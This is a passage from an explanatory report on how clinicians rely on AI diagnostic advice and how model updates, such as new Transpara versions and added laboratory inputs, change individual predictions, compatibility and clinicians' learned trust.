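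Dratsch and colleagues' figures have no such baseline, so they don't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking experiment that does have one, in which ten readers from the British screening service read 60 mammography examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. With the prompts, readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The experiment was small and included far more AI errors than usual, but it is good evidence that the absence of a flag can lead readers to miss cancers they would have found by themselves.

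The evidence from autism diagnosis is much weaker. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's medical notes and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each read four real cases, two with the software and two without. They correctly decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

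Participants were right 66.7% of the time without the software, so correct suggestions brought no visible benefit. The 40% figure comes from only ten decisions, four of them correct. Six of the ten concerned one child, whose notes contained a sentence, left in by mistake, saying that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not. Two of six participants got this case right with the software, compared with three of six without it. These numbers are too small to show how strongly wrong suggestions influence people.

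The participants were no less confident when the software was wrong (an average of 1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2) than when it was right (1.31).

### Clinicians who reject correct advice

The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study gave far more wrong answers by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the correct answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%). Their overall accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, but it would have risen to 79% if they had adopted the AI's answer every time.

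The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues mostly kept their own opinion, and whether the AI was right made little difference. The paper reports greater reliance on correct advice than on wrong advice. This is true of the weight of advice, which measures how far people moved their ratings, but the difference was very small (about a tenth of a standard deviation). In the counts of changed answers, wrong advice was slightly more persuasive. The two measures can differ because a small movement counts towards the weight of advice but changes the answer only if the rating crosses a cut-off. The researchers also scored any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of the ratings counted as errors were expressions of doubt.

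Doubts about accuracy may help explain this. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 24.6% were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer and 39.4% were not. Only 8.2% rated the accuracy of current tools as good, while 41% felt they had too little experience to judge.

Dermatologists resisted correct AI advice less often in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* (2020), a study of melanoma images. Those who were wrong when the AI was right switched to its answer 46% of the time, so they rejected correct advice in just over half of these cases, compared with 90% in the newer study.

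Physicians can also gain little from a very capable language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who used conventional resources with physicians who could also use GPT-4. For the trial's 50 participants, *Augmentation or erosion?* reports median scores of 74% without the model and 76% with it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers proposed that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or had prompted the model poorly, but the trial tested neither explanation.

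The trial used a model that is now old, and other researchers have since had better results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomized trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks, and other work suggesting that the benefits are larger when physicians receive training or when the model has a defined place in the diagnostic process.

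The rate at which clinicians override alerts is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the alerts were correct. When outside researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of its alerts were correct and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Suppose staff act on 15 of every 100 of these alerts and override the other 85. The 15 could include all 12 correct alerts or none of them. The override rate would be 85% either way, but staff would be using the alerts very well in the first case and very badly in the second.

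### Why the results differ

How closely reliance follows accuracy depends partly on how easily a clinician can check the advice. A radiologist can check a flag by looking at the marked area, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. In the experiment with nurses, participants trusted the advice less on cases they found hard, but they also seemed worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice on those cases.

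Reliance also depends on expertise in the task. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) tested 50 general practitioners (GPs) on skin lesions, with advice from a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but only 10% disagreed with a wrong diagnosis. The dermatologists in Küper's study, judging similar images, kept 86% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. The studies differed in other ways, but a specialist has more reason than a GP to trust their own judgment of a skin lesion.

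Küper's and Rainey's participants also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them less willing to change it. Dratsch's radiologists already had the suggestion when they gave their assessment, so it could shape their opinion from the start. But the GPs also gave a first opinion, and most still failed to reject the wrong diagnosis, so answering first is not enough to protect a clinician who is unsure of the subject.

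The share of advice that was wrong ranged from about a fifth in the dermatology study to just over half in the nursing one. A good screening tool would be wrong much less often, so clinicians would see far fewer errors in practice than in these experiments. They may be more likely to follow each one, though, because people who rarely see errors tend to become less watchful. But a high error rate doesn't guarantee caution, since the nurses were still accepting about half of the wrong advice after repeated feedback.

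People may also behave differently when a real patient is involved. Dratsch's radiologists believed in the AI system but knew their readings would not affect anyone's treatment. About 43% of Rainey's participants viewed the images on a mobile phone, which is poorly suited to finding fractures. A clinician treating a patient has a stronger reason to check the advice, and often has better images and colleagues to consult, but may have less time. None of these experiments measured the net effect of these differences.

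Whether advice comes from a machine may matter less than one would expect. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary tendency to accept advice when uncertain.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

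Experience helped Dratsch's radiologists, but even the very experienced group chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Experience made a clear difference when the suggestion was too high on the BI-RADS scale. The researchers measured how far these suggestions pulled the radiologists' ratings, and the average was 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

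The dermatologists with more years in the field were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but also less likely to follow it when it was right. Their resistance to wrong advice therefore seems to come partly from following advice less often overall. Advice raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points among dermatologists with up to five years' experience and by 1.1 points among those with more, a difference that could easily be chance.

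The autism study found a similar pattern, though its numbers were very small. When the software was wrong, participants who had completed their medical training made 4 correct decisions out of 6, and trainees made none out of 4. When the software was right, the trained participants made 9 correct decisions out of 16 and the trainees made 11. Leroy and colleagues interpret this as useful scepticism that may sometimes go too far.

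Rainey's qualified radiographers lost less accuracy than the students when the model was wrong (4.3 points against 9.6) and gained slightly more when it was right (14.7 against 13.0). They also reported changing their minds less often after seeing its output (19.3% of cases against 32.7%). One would expect this if experience helps people recognise which advice deserves attention, although the two groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

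Years of practice may be a poor measure of the knowledge clinicians need to recognize wrong advice. The GPs who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting the wrong advice about skin lesions than those who didn't. A cardiologist with 20 years' experience may therefore have trouble recognizing a language model's wrong advice about a rash.

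## What does an update change in a tool's answers?

An update can change any part of a tool, from its training data to what the clinician sees on screen. A supplier may add training cases, replace the model's architecture (the arrangement of its internal calculations), give the model new kinds of information about the patient, move the threshold or introduce new categories of finding. Any of these changes can raise the tool's average accuracy while making it wrong on cases it used to get right.

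Suppose the old version of a tool is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the new version is right on 920 of them. The update may have corrected 20 errors and introduced none, or it may have corrected 70 and introduced 50. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92% either way, but the second update would make the tool wrong on 50 cases where clinicians had learned from experience to trust it.

### Five versions of a Moscow tool

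Celsus Mammography marks possible signs of breast cancer on mammograms and estimates the probability of cancer in each breast. Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, tested five versions of the tool on a set of 100 examinations from Moscow clinics, half of them with suspicious findings. Two of the nine authors worked for the developer.

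| Version | Main changes | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Starting version | 0.73 | 62% | 84% |
| 0.15 | More training data, new image processing, partly new architecture | 0.81 | 68% | 84% |
| 0.16 | More training data, new output categories | 0.91 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.17 | More training data, new architecture, more output categories | 0.94 | 92% | 78% |
| 0.18 | – | 0.91 | 85% | 93% |

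Version 0.17 had the highest AUC but the lowest specificity. In screening, a fall in specificity from 86% to 78% would add nearly 800 false flags for every 10,000 women. The test is weak evidence of such a fall, because it included only about 50 normal examinations and the difference amounts to four extra false flags. The testers also chose a new threshold for each version to best balance sensitivity and specificity, so part of the change may come from the choice of threshold.

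Some of the changes affected both the tool's accuracy and what radiologists saw. Radiologists had asked for more clinically relevant output, so in version 0.16 the developer added labels for fibrocystic changes, which are benign, and BI-RADS categories. Version 0.17 added inverted nipples, skin thickening and a rating of image quality. A radiologist would have had to learn how much to rely on these new labels, even on images where the estimated probability of cancer stayed the same.

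The tool was updated to versions 0.16 and 0.17 while Moscow clinics were using it. Each month an expert radiologist scored a sample of its output, and the scores generally rose but dipped in months 15 and 16. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the dip to a change of expert in month 15. But the developer also installed version 0.17 that month, so it is unclear from the scores whether the new expert was stricter or the new version was worse.

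### Transpara: the same mammograms, two versions

Larsen and colleagues studied far more examinations, and they compared the results of the old version of Transpara (1.7) and the new one (2.1) for each cancer. According to the supplier, version 2.1 has a different architecture and was trained on more images from different makes of mammography machine and different breast centres. AuntMinnie's *FDA clears latest version of Transpara breast AI software* reports that it can also compare a suspicious area with up to three earlier examinations from the past six years.

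For cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the AUC improved clearly, from 0.949 (95% confidence interval 0.939 to 0.959) to 0.976 (0.970 to 0.981). The table shows how the scores of individual cancers changed, with 10 counted as the top score.

| | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Top score from both versions | 631 | 66 |
| Rose into the top score | 58 | 23 |
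| Dropped out of the top score | 11 | 24 |
| Lower score from both versions | 37 | 87 |
| Total | 737 | 200 |

The number of interval cancers with the top score fell only from 90 to 89, but 47 interval cancers, nearly a quarter of the total, moved into or out of that score, compared with 9% of screen-detected cancers.

The screen-detected cancers that rose into the top score were fairly small. The invasive ones had a median diameter of 9 mm, compared with 13 mm for those that both versions scored 10. In 23 of the 58 cases, only one of the two radiologists had read the examination as abnormal. A top score could be particularly useful on these examinations, because a radiologist working alone might well have missed the cancer.

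Larsen and colleagues were surprised that any screen-detected cancers dropped out of the top score. Both radiologists had rated 3 of the 11 that did as at least moderately suspicious, so the new version lowered the scores of some cancers that were not especially subtle. Six of the ten invasive cancers in this group were grade 3, the most aggressive grade, compared with about a quarter of all invasive screen-detected cancers. Ten cases are too few to show that the new version is worse at recognising aggressive tumours, but an increase in AUC doesn't rule that out.

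Of the 24 interval cancers that lost their top score of 10 in the new version, 20 came from examinations that both radiologists had read as normal. The old version's score might have made someone look again. Some of those scores were probably right by chance, since both versions gave a 10 to about a tenth of all examinations and most interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram. Even so, a hospital that switched versions would have gained a chance to catch some interval cancers and lost a chance to catch others, and neither change would have been visible in the overall figures.

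The new version also gave the top score of 10 to more healthy women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily. Among 3,071 such examinations, the share with that score rose from 25.2% to 31.4%, an increase of 189 examinations, or 24%. The published counts imply that top scores rose by only about 4% among examinations that had not led to a recall. The new version therefore gave higher scores to examinations that had worried radiologists, whether or not the woman had cancer, but it did no better overall on the interval cancers. Its scores may now agree more closely with radiologists' judgments, which would make it more accurate by most measures but a less independent check on radiologists' mistakes.

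The share of top-scoring examinations that involved cancer barely changed with the update, from 6.1% to 6.2%. Low scores (1 to 7) became more reassuring. About 1 in 860 women with a low score had cancer under the old version, compared with 1 in 1,045 under the new one. But all of this improvement came from screen-detected cancers, of which 32 had low scores under the old version and 10 under the new one. Interval cancers with low scores rose slightly, from 61 to 67. A radiologist could reasonably trust the new version's low scores more, but not as protection against the cancers that radiologists tend to miss.

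These results come from two Norwegian centres that used one make of mammography machine. The radiologists made their original decisions without seeing either version's scores, so the study can't show how many extra cancers the update would have helped them detect or how many extra false recalls it would have caused.

### How much of the change is chance?

A patient's score can change even when an update makes no real improvement. Developers usually start training a neural network from random values and show it the training cases in random order, so repeating the process with the same data produces a slightly different model.

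In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained each of several models 100 times to measure how much a patient's risk estimate changes when a model is retrained. One test used simulated patients, so their true risks were known. Miller and Blume trained a neural network on the same 500 cases every time and changed only the random elements of training. For patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient typically spanned about 14 percentage points, even though the network's overall accuracy stayed close to 73%.

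When the researchers also drew a new set of 500 training cases each time, the range widened to 49 points. With 5,000 cases, it was about 15 points. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, was as accurate as the network, but its estimates varied less. When fitted using a procedure with no random element, it produced identical estimates each time from the same data.

Such variation affects a clinician's decision mainly when a patient's score is close to the threshold. Miller and Blume also used records from a large trial of heart attack treatment, where the threshold was a 7% risk of death within 30 days. The neural network's estimates again varied more than those from logistic regression, but much of the variation was among patients far above 7%, who would have counted as high-risk anyway.

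Random variation may explain some of the movement in Transpara's scores. Of the 23 interval cancers that rose to a score of 10, 19 had previously scored 8 or 9, so a modest change could have moved them to 10. But commercial developers generally train on far more than 5,000 cases, and nobody outside the company has retrained Transpara to see how much its scores vary by chance.

New training data can also change individual predictions without much effect on the average. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) simulated a series of updates using records from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicted which patients would have more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar in a given week. The researchers divided the patients into six groups by date and retrained the model as each new group became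 available.

Up to 7% of predictions switched between high and low risk from one retraining to the next. Some patients had unstable predictions, meaning that more than a fifth of their predictions switched. This was true of about 4.2% of older children compared with 1.3% of younger ones, and of 5.4% of patients from lower-income households compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. Comparing the groups' AUCs did not always reveal these differences in stability.

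Leaving the model alone was a poor alternative, since its AUC averaged about 0.61 without retraining and about 0.65 when the researchers retrained it on all past data. Retraining on only the latest group of patients barely improved AUC. Even the best of these models was weak, and a more accurate tool might have fewer borderline predictions that an update could switch.

### When only some patients have the new data

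An update that adds a new input can cause a more predictable kind of error. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated such an update in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, using past records from two American emergency departments. No clinician saw the results, so the study measures missed alerts, not harm to patients.

The original model estimated each patient's risk three hours after arrival from information such as age, vital signs and how urgent the case had seemed at triage. The researchers then built two replacements from the same larger set of records. One used the same inputs as the original, as in ordinary retraining. The other also used laboratory results when they were available, as they were for 83% of visits at the first hospital. In one test, the models predicted which patients the hospital would admit, and the researchers put the 20% of patients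 with the highest scores on an alert list.

Adding laboratory results raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.802 at the first hospital, and the list included 38.4% of all admitted patients instead of 35.9%. But it included only 4.2% of the admitted patients who had no laboratory results (38 of 889 in a typical test), compared with 18.8% (167 of 889) after ordinary retraining. At the second hospital, it included 4.9% of these patients instead of 22.6%.

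The main reason is that doctors order tests for patients who look ill. At the first hospital, about 92% of the patients who were later admitted had results within three hours, compared with 77% of the others. The model therefore learned to treat missing results as a sign of lower risk. When the researchers gave the model only a yes or no for whether a patient had results, the share of untested admitted patients on the list still fell to 9.6%. When they gave it random numbers instead of the results, the share stayed at 18.7%.

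Adding the laboratory results also changed how the model used its old inputs. Its weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41. Older patients were more likely to have tests, and the researchers think the results replaced part of the information that age had provided. This makes sense for patients who have results, but for untested patients the model relies less on age and has no results to use instead. The researchers looked at pairs of untested patients in which the original model had correctly ranked the one who needed admission above the one who did not. Ordinary retraining reversed the order in 4.0% of these pairs, and the update with laboratory results reversed it in 5.7%. With a model built from decision trees, most of the extra reversals disappeared, but untested patients still dropped off the alert list.

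The update's lower scores have a reasonable justification. The hospital admitted 22.7% of untested patients, while the ordinary retrained model predicted 33.9% and the updated one 26.7%. Some untested patients had therefore been on the list because the model overestimated their risk. Admission is also partly a doctor's decision, and doctors may order tests because they already expect to admit someone. However, the update was no better at identifying which untested patients were seriously ill, and an early alert might be especially useful for these patients.

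The same thing happened when the model predicted death or admission to intensive care, which depend more on how ill the patient is. At the first hospital, a list of the 5% of patients at highest risk included 22.7% of the untested patients who had one of these outcomes, compared with 30.7% after ordinary retraining. Each test included only about 24 such patients, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

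Siddappa and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the loss. Penalising the new model for reversing rankings that the original had got right raised the share of untested admitted patients on the list from 4.2% to 11.3%. Keeping the original model's scores for untested patients raised it to 13.9%. Neither method fully prevented the loss, because tested patients could still move above untested ones.

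Separate thresholds worked much better. The researchers kept the updated scores but used a lower threshold for untested patients, so that they received the same share of alerts as after ordinary retraining (about 6% at the first hospital). The list then included 18.7% of untested admitted patients at the first hospital and 22.4% at the second. Separate thresholds only slightly reduced the share of all admitted patients on the list at the first hospital, from 38.4% to 38.1%.

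A hospital that used separate thresholds would have to decide what share of alerts untested patients should get. Copying the share from the old model also copies any unfairness in that share, and does not ensure that alerts are restored equally to every group of untested patients. Among untested Black patients who were admitted at the first hospital, the list included 14.2% after ordinary retraining, 3.9% after the update and 11.7% with separate thresholds.

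### Which version did the Swedish trial test?

Updates also make it harder to know whether the evidence for a tool still applies. The strongest evidence for Transpara comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial whose final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists.

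Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and specificity was the same in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. This 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial showed that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

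ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026) confirms that the trial tested version 1.7.0. The FDA (2024), the US medical device regulator, cleared version 2.1 in November 2024, and Larsen and colleagues report that it became available for clinical use in December. ScreenPoint's article, published in April 2026, discusses what the trial could mean for American screening but does not mention version 2.1 or state whether hospitals can still buy version 1.7.

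The trial offers some reassurance to a hospital using version 2.1. Under the trial's rules, two radiologists would read any examination with a score of 10. In Norway, version 2.1 gave that score to more of the screen-detected cancers while adding few examinations overall, so Larsen and colleagues suggest that it might find even more cancers at screening than the version in the trial. But the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, and for those the Norwegian comparison found no overall gain and many changed scores. These two studies don't show whether version 2.1 would produce the same interval cancer rate as the trial's version.

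Repeating the trial for each version would take too long. Researchers have to wait about two years after screening to count the interval cancers, so follow-up of the last women in MASAI ended around the time version 2.1 became available. The final results came out more than a year later, four years and nine months after the first woman joined. A trial of version 2.1 that began in December 2024 and took as long would produce final results in September 2029.

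## What does an update do to clinicians who learned the old version?

When a hospital installs a new version of a tool, its clinicians still have the habits they formed with the old one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, argue that these habits can make people less accurate with a better tool. They imagine a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital after discharge. The system is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she may trust the system and take the wrong action for some of these patients.

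### A game with a changing adviser

Bansal and colleagues tested the argument on online workers, who played a game in which they labelled 150 boxes as defective or not. An AI adviser called Marvin suggested a label for each box and was right 80% of the time at first. The researchers set the correct labels at random, so players could not learn to judge the boxes on their own. But Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square, and players could learn the rule because they saw the result after each box.

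Accepting Marvin's label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could also compute the correct answer, which earned nothing. On average, 80 of every 100 labels were correct, so someone who always accepted would break even. Someone who knew the rule would accept those 80, compute the other 20, and earn $3.20.

After 75 boxes, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, Marvin kept making some of its old errors but made no new ones (for instance, it was now wrong only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares), and these players did better than they would have without the update. For another group, Marvin began to make errors on boxes it used to get right. Until these players learned the new rule, they did worse than if Marvin had stayed at 80%.

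The payoffs help explain the difference. After the first kind of update, a player who didn't notice the change would still earn $3.20 per 100 boxes, and learning the new rule would add only 20 cents. After the second kind, the 80 boxes that player accepts could include all 15 errors. The player would then gain $2.60 from the 65 correct labels and lose $2.40 on the 15 wrong ones, leaving 20 cents. The researchers set a high penalty for mistakes to imitate high-stakes work. If a mistake had cost only 4 cents, the same player would have kept $2.00.

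Unlike these players, clinicians can often check the advice against the image or the patient, so they would catch some of the new errors. But they also rarely find out quickly whether the advice was right, so they would probably take much longer to learn the new pattern.

### The same effect in 1,000 cases

A large improvement in a tool can make a clinician who uses it less accurate. Suppose a clinician sees 700 cases of type A and 300 of type B, and can tell the two types apart. The old tool is right on 95% of type A cases and 45% of type B cases. The clinician has learned this, so they follow the tool on type A cases and decide type B cases without it, with 75% accuracy. The new version is right on 90% of both types.

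| | Type A: right out of 700 | Type B: right out of 300 | Total right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool alone | 665 | 135 | 800 |
| Clinician with old tool | 665 | 225 | 890 |
| New tool alone | 630 | 270 | 900 |
| Clinician with new tool, old habits | 630 | 225 | 855 |
| Clinician with new tool, after relearning | 630 | 270 | 900 |

The tool's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the combined accuracy of the clinician and the tool falls from 89% to 85.5%. The clinician accepts 35 more errors on type A and gets no benefit from the improvement on type B, because they ignore the tool there. Once they learn to follow it on both types, they get 900 cases right, only 10 more than before the update.

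The clinician could easily miss both changes. The error rate on type A has gone from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10, which is hard to notice without prompt feedback. To notice the change on type B, they would have to start paying attention to advice they had good reason to ignore.

The harm depends on where the new version improves. If it had stayed at 95% on type A and risen to about 78% on type B, it would also have been right on 900 cases. The clinician would then have stayed at 890 with their old habits and reached 900 after relearning.

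### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user if it introduces no errors in the cases where that user rightly trusted the old version. They write this as a rule that must hold for every case x:

If m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)), then A(x, h₂(x)).

Here m(x) means that the user trusts the tool on case x, h₁(x) and h₂(x) are the old and new versions' answers, and A means that an answer is right. The update in the hospital example breaks this rule for the doctor who trusts the system on elderly patients, but it might not for a colleague who never trusted it on them.

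Developers can't usually track what each user trusts, so the researchers also define a globally compatible update, which gets every case right that the old version got right. Few updates achieve this. The compatibility score measures how close an update comes:

Compatibility score = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right.

In the 1,000-case example, the old version is right on 800 cases. The new version could also be right on anywhere from 700 to 765 of these, depending on how the two versions' errors overlap, so the score could be anywhere from 87.5% to 95.6%. The clinician with old habits gets 855 cases right whatever the score, because that total depends only on how many type A cases the new version gets right. A supplier that reports a single score for all cases therefore leaves out what this clinician most needs to know, which is how often the new version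 is right on type A cases.

Transpara's compatibility score varies considerably between types of case. Suppose a Transpara score of 10, the highest, counts as the right answer for a cancer. In Larsen and colleagues' comparison, the old version gave a 10 to 642 screen-detected cancers and the new version gave a 10 to 631 of those, so the compatibility score is 98.3%. The old version also gave a 10 to 90 interval cancers, but the new version gave a 10 to only 66 of those, or 73.3%. The compatibility score for all cancers together is 95.2%, so someone who saw only that figure would miss the much lower score for interval cancers.

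The low figure for interval cancers probably overstates how much skill the tool lost, since around 20 of the old version's 90 top scores may have been right by chance. The change also wouldn't have disrupted many habits, because radiologists get so little feedback on these cancers. But it could still matter a great deal to the women whose cancers lost the top score.

Bansal and colleagues also measured the compatibility of ordinary updates. They trained models on 200 cases and new versions on 5,000, and reported scores between 0.40 and 0.76. The lowest score was for a model predicting deaths in hospital, even though its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77. By the formula, a score of 0.40 would mean that the new version got 60% of the cases wrong that the old one got right. If the old version had been right on 80% of cases, the new one could have been right on at most 52%, which is hard to believe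 of a model that had become better at ranking patients.

The paper also states that the score is 0 when all of the new version's errors are new, but this doesn't follow from the formula. It would be true of a different measure, the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. The reported scores are therefore weak evidence that updates usually undo much of what users have learned. Other researchers have since proposed one measure that uses wrong predictions instead of correct ones and another that compares the two versions' explanations, according to *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026).

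### Tools that rank patients

The compatibility score requires a right or wrong answer for each case, so a tool that gives risk scores needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold can change the result. In *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, Ötleş, Denton and Wiens (2023) give an example in which both versions rank every patient who has the outcome above every patient who doesn't. The compatibility score is still 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on the new version's threshold.

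They propose a measure that uses pairs of patients, one who has the outcome (such as death in hospital) and one who doesn't. A model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the higher risk to the patient who has the outcome. While the AUC counts the pairs that one model ranks correctly, the new measure compares the two versions pair by pair:

Rank-based compatibility = pairs that both versions rank correctly ÷ pairs that the old version ranked correctly.

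In an example with 11 patients and 30 pairs, the old version ranks 26 pairs correctly and the new one ranks 28 correctly. The new version corrects three of the four pairs that the old one got wrong, but it misranks one of the 26 that the old one ranked correctly, so its rank-based compatibility is 25 out of 26, or 96%.

If the new version's AUC is at least as high as the old one's, and both are better than chance, the measure cannot fall below a certain value:

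Lowest possible rank-based compatibility = (old AUC + new AUC − 1) ÷ old AUC.

For an update that raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.85, the minimum is about 81%, so a result of 85% would be close to the worst possible, even though it might sound good. Ötleş and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what counts as a good value.

They tested whether developers could improve compatibility by training for it. Using the records of 8,577 intensive-care patients, they trained models to predict from the first 48 hours who would die in hospital. They then trained updated models on more data, some in the standard way and some with a penalty for reversing pairs of patients that the old model had ranked correctly. They repeated the process on 40 random splits of the data.

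With one choice of settings, the penalty raised the average rank-based compatibility from 0.947 to 0.966, a difference of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035). This means the update reversed 3.4% of correctly ranked pairs, down from 5.3% without the penalty. The AUC was 0.009 lower with the penalty. This loss was not significant, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011, so the true loss could be zero or substantial.

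Ötleş and colleagues suggest using Bansal's score for tools that send an alert above a fixed threshold, and their own for tools that clinicians use to rank patients. This is sensible, but they did not test either measure with users. Preserving the order within a group may also fail to protect the patients in it, as Siddappa and colleagues found with emergency patients who had no laboratory results.

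### The price of compatibility

A new version can score 100% for compatibility by copying the old one, including its mistakes. Siddappa and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs the old version ranked wrongly that the new one ranks correctly. The aim is to keep the old version's correct answers and fix its wrong ones, but these goals can conflict.

Developers normally train a model to make a measure of its prediction error as small as possible. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which counts the error again for the cases that the old version got right:

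Total penalty = prediction error + λ × prediction error on cases the old version got right.

A larger λ (lambda) makes the new version more compatible. In tests on predicting reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more sharply. The longer version of the paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), also presents this as a balance that developers can choose.

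If the old model ranked 75 of every 100 pairs correctly (an assumed figure), the average results for intensive care suggest that the penalty would have preserved about 1.4 correct rankings per 100 pairs but lost about 2.3 corrections of the old model's mistakes. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many of the preserved rankings clinicians were relying on, which the study did not measure.

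Sometimes developers can avoid the trade-off. In the diabetes simulation by Bilionis and colleagues, the method that retrained on all past data had both the better AUC and the more stable predictions.

The value of compatibility also depends on how quickly clinicians relearn and how often updates arrive. In the 1,000-case example, the clinician makes 35 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 cases than before the update while they keep their old habits, and 10 more per 1,000 afterwards. If they keep those habits for 2,000 cases, they need another 7,000 to make up the loss. Ötleş and colleagues note that Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York updates its prostate cancer models every year. With a similarly disruptive update each year, the clinician in the example would need to see 9,000 cases a year to make up the loss from each update before the next one.

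A fully compatible update could be safe but useless to this clinician. Suppose the new version gets the same type A cases right as before, and its accuracy on type B rises from 45% to about 62% with no new errors. The tool's overall accuracy rises to 85%, but the clinician still does better alone on type B, so the pair's total stays at 890 correct cases. Where clinicians ignore a tool, improving it helps only if it becomes more accurate than they are, or if they can recognise the cases where it is right.

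### Changing the explanation but not the advice

Some updates also change the reasons a tool shows for its advice. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) tested how this affected American online workers, none recruited as clinicians. In one experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. In two others, 394 and 412 people predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan, a subject they had some common-sense knowledge of.

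Each participant judged 30 cases. For each case, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's prediction and the two features that had most influenced it, and then gave a final answer. After 15 cases, the researchers announced an update. Everyone in an experiment kept getting the same predictions, but some now saw different features. Nobody learned whether the predictions were right.

Participants could tell that the explanations had changed, especially if they had understood the old version well. Wang and Yin found that the change had no reliable effect on how often people's final answers matched the AI's. In the loan experiments, however, it affected how much people said they trusted the AI. Among those who had understood the old version best, stated trust rose by about half a standard deviation when the explanations switched from irrelevant features, such as the month of the loan, to relevant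 ones, such as the borrower's credit score. It fell by about the same amount when they switched from relevant features to irrelevant ones.

A hospital that surveyed its staff after such an update might therefore find a clear change in trust without any change in behaviour. But the experiments' measure of behaviour was fairly insensitive, because it included cases where the person and the AI had agreed from the start. They also couldn't test Bansal's argument, because the advice did not depend on which version a participant received.

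No published experiment appears to have updated a tool while clinicians were using it and measured how their decisions changed. The closest experiments are by Dratsch and colleagues and by Choudhury and colleagues. In both, participants received wrong advice after a run of correct advice, but neither had a comparison group that could isolate the effect of the change. A better test would let clinicians learn a tool's weaknesses, then randomly assign them a compatible update, an incompatible one or none.

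Clinicians might adapt better than the players in Bansal's game. Wang and Yin cite earlier research in which people with enough expertise in a subject adjusted their trust as they observed a model's performance. But clinicians would have to see how the model performs, and they often can't.

### When nobody can tell why the answer changed

Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and history into a diagnostic tool and gets a diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters identical information for another patient and gets a different diagnosis. The new answer might correct an old mistake or introduce a new one. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls it "update opacity" when even experts can't tell from inspecting a model why the current version answers differently from an earlier one on the same input.

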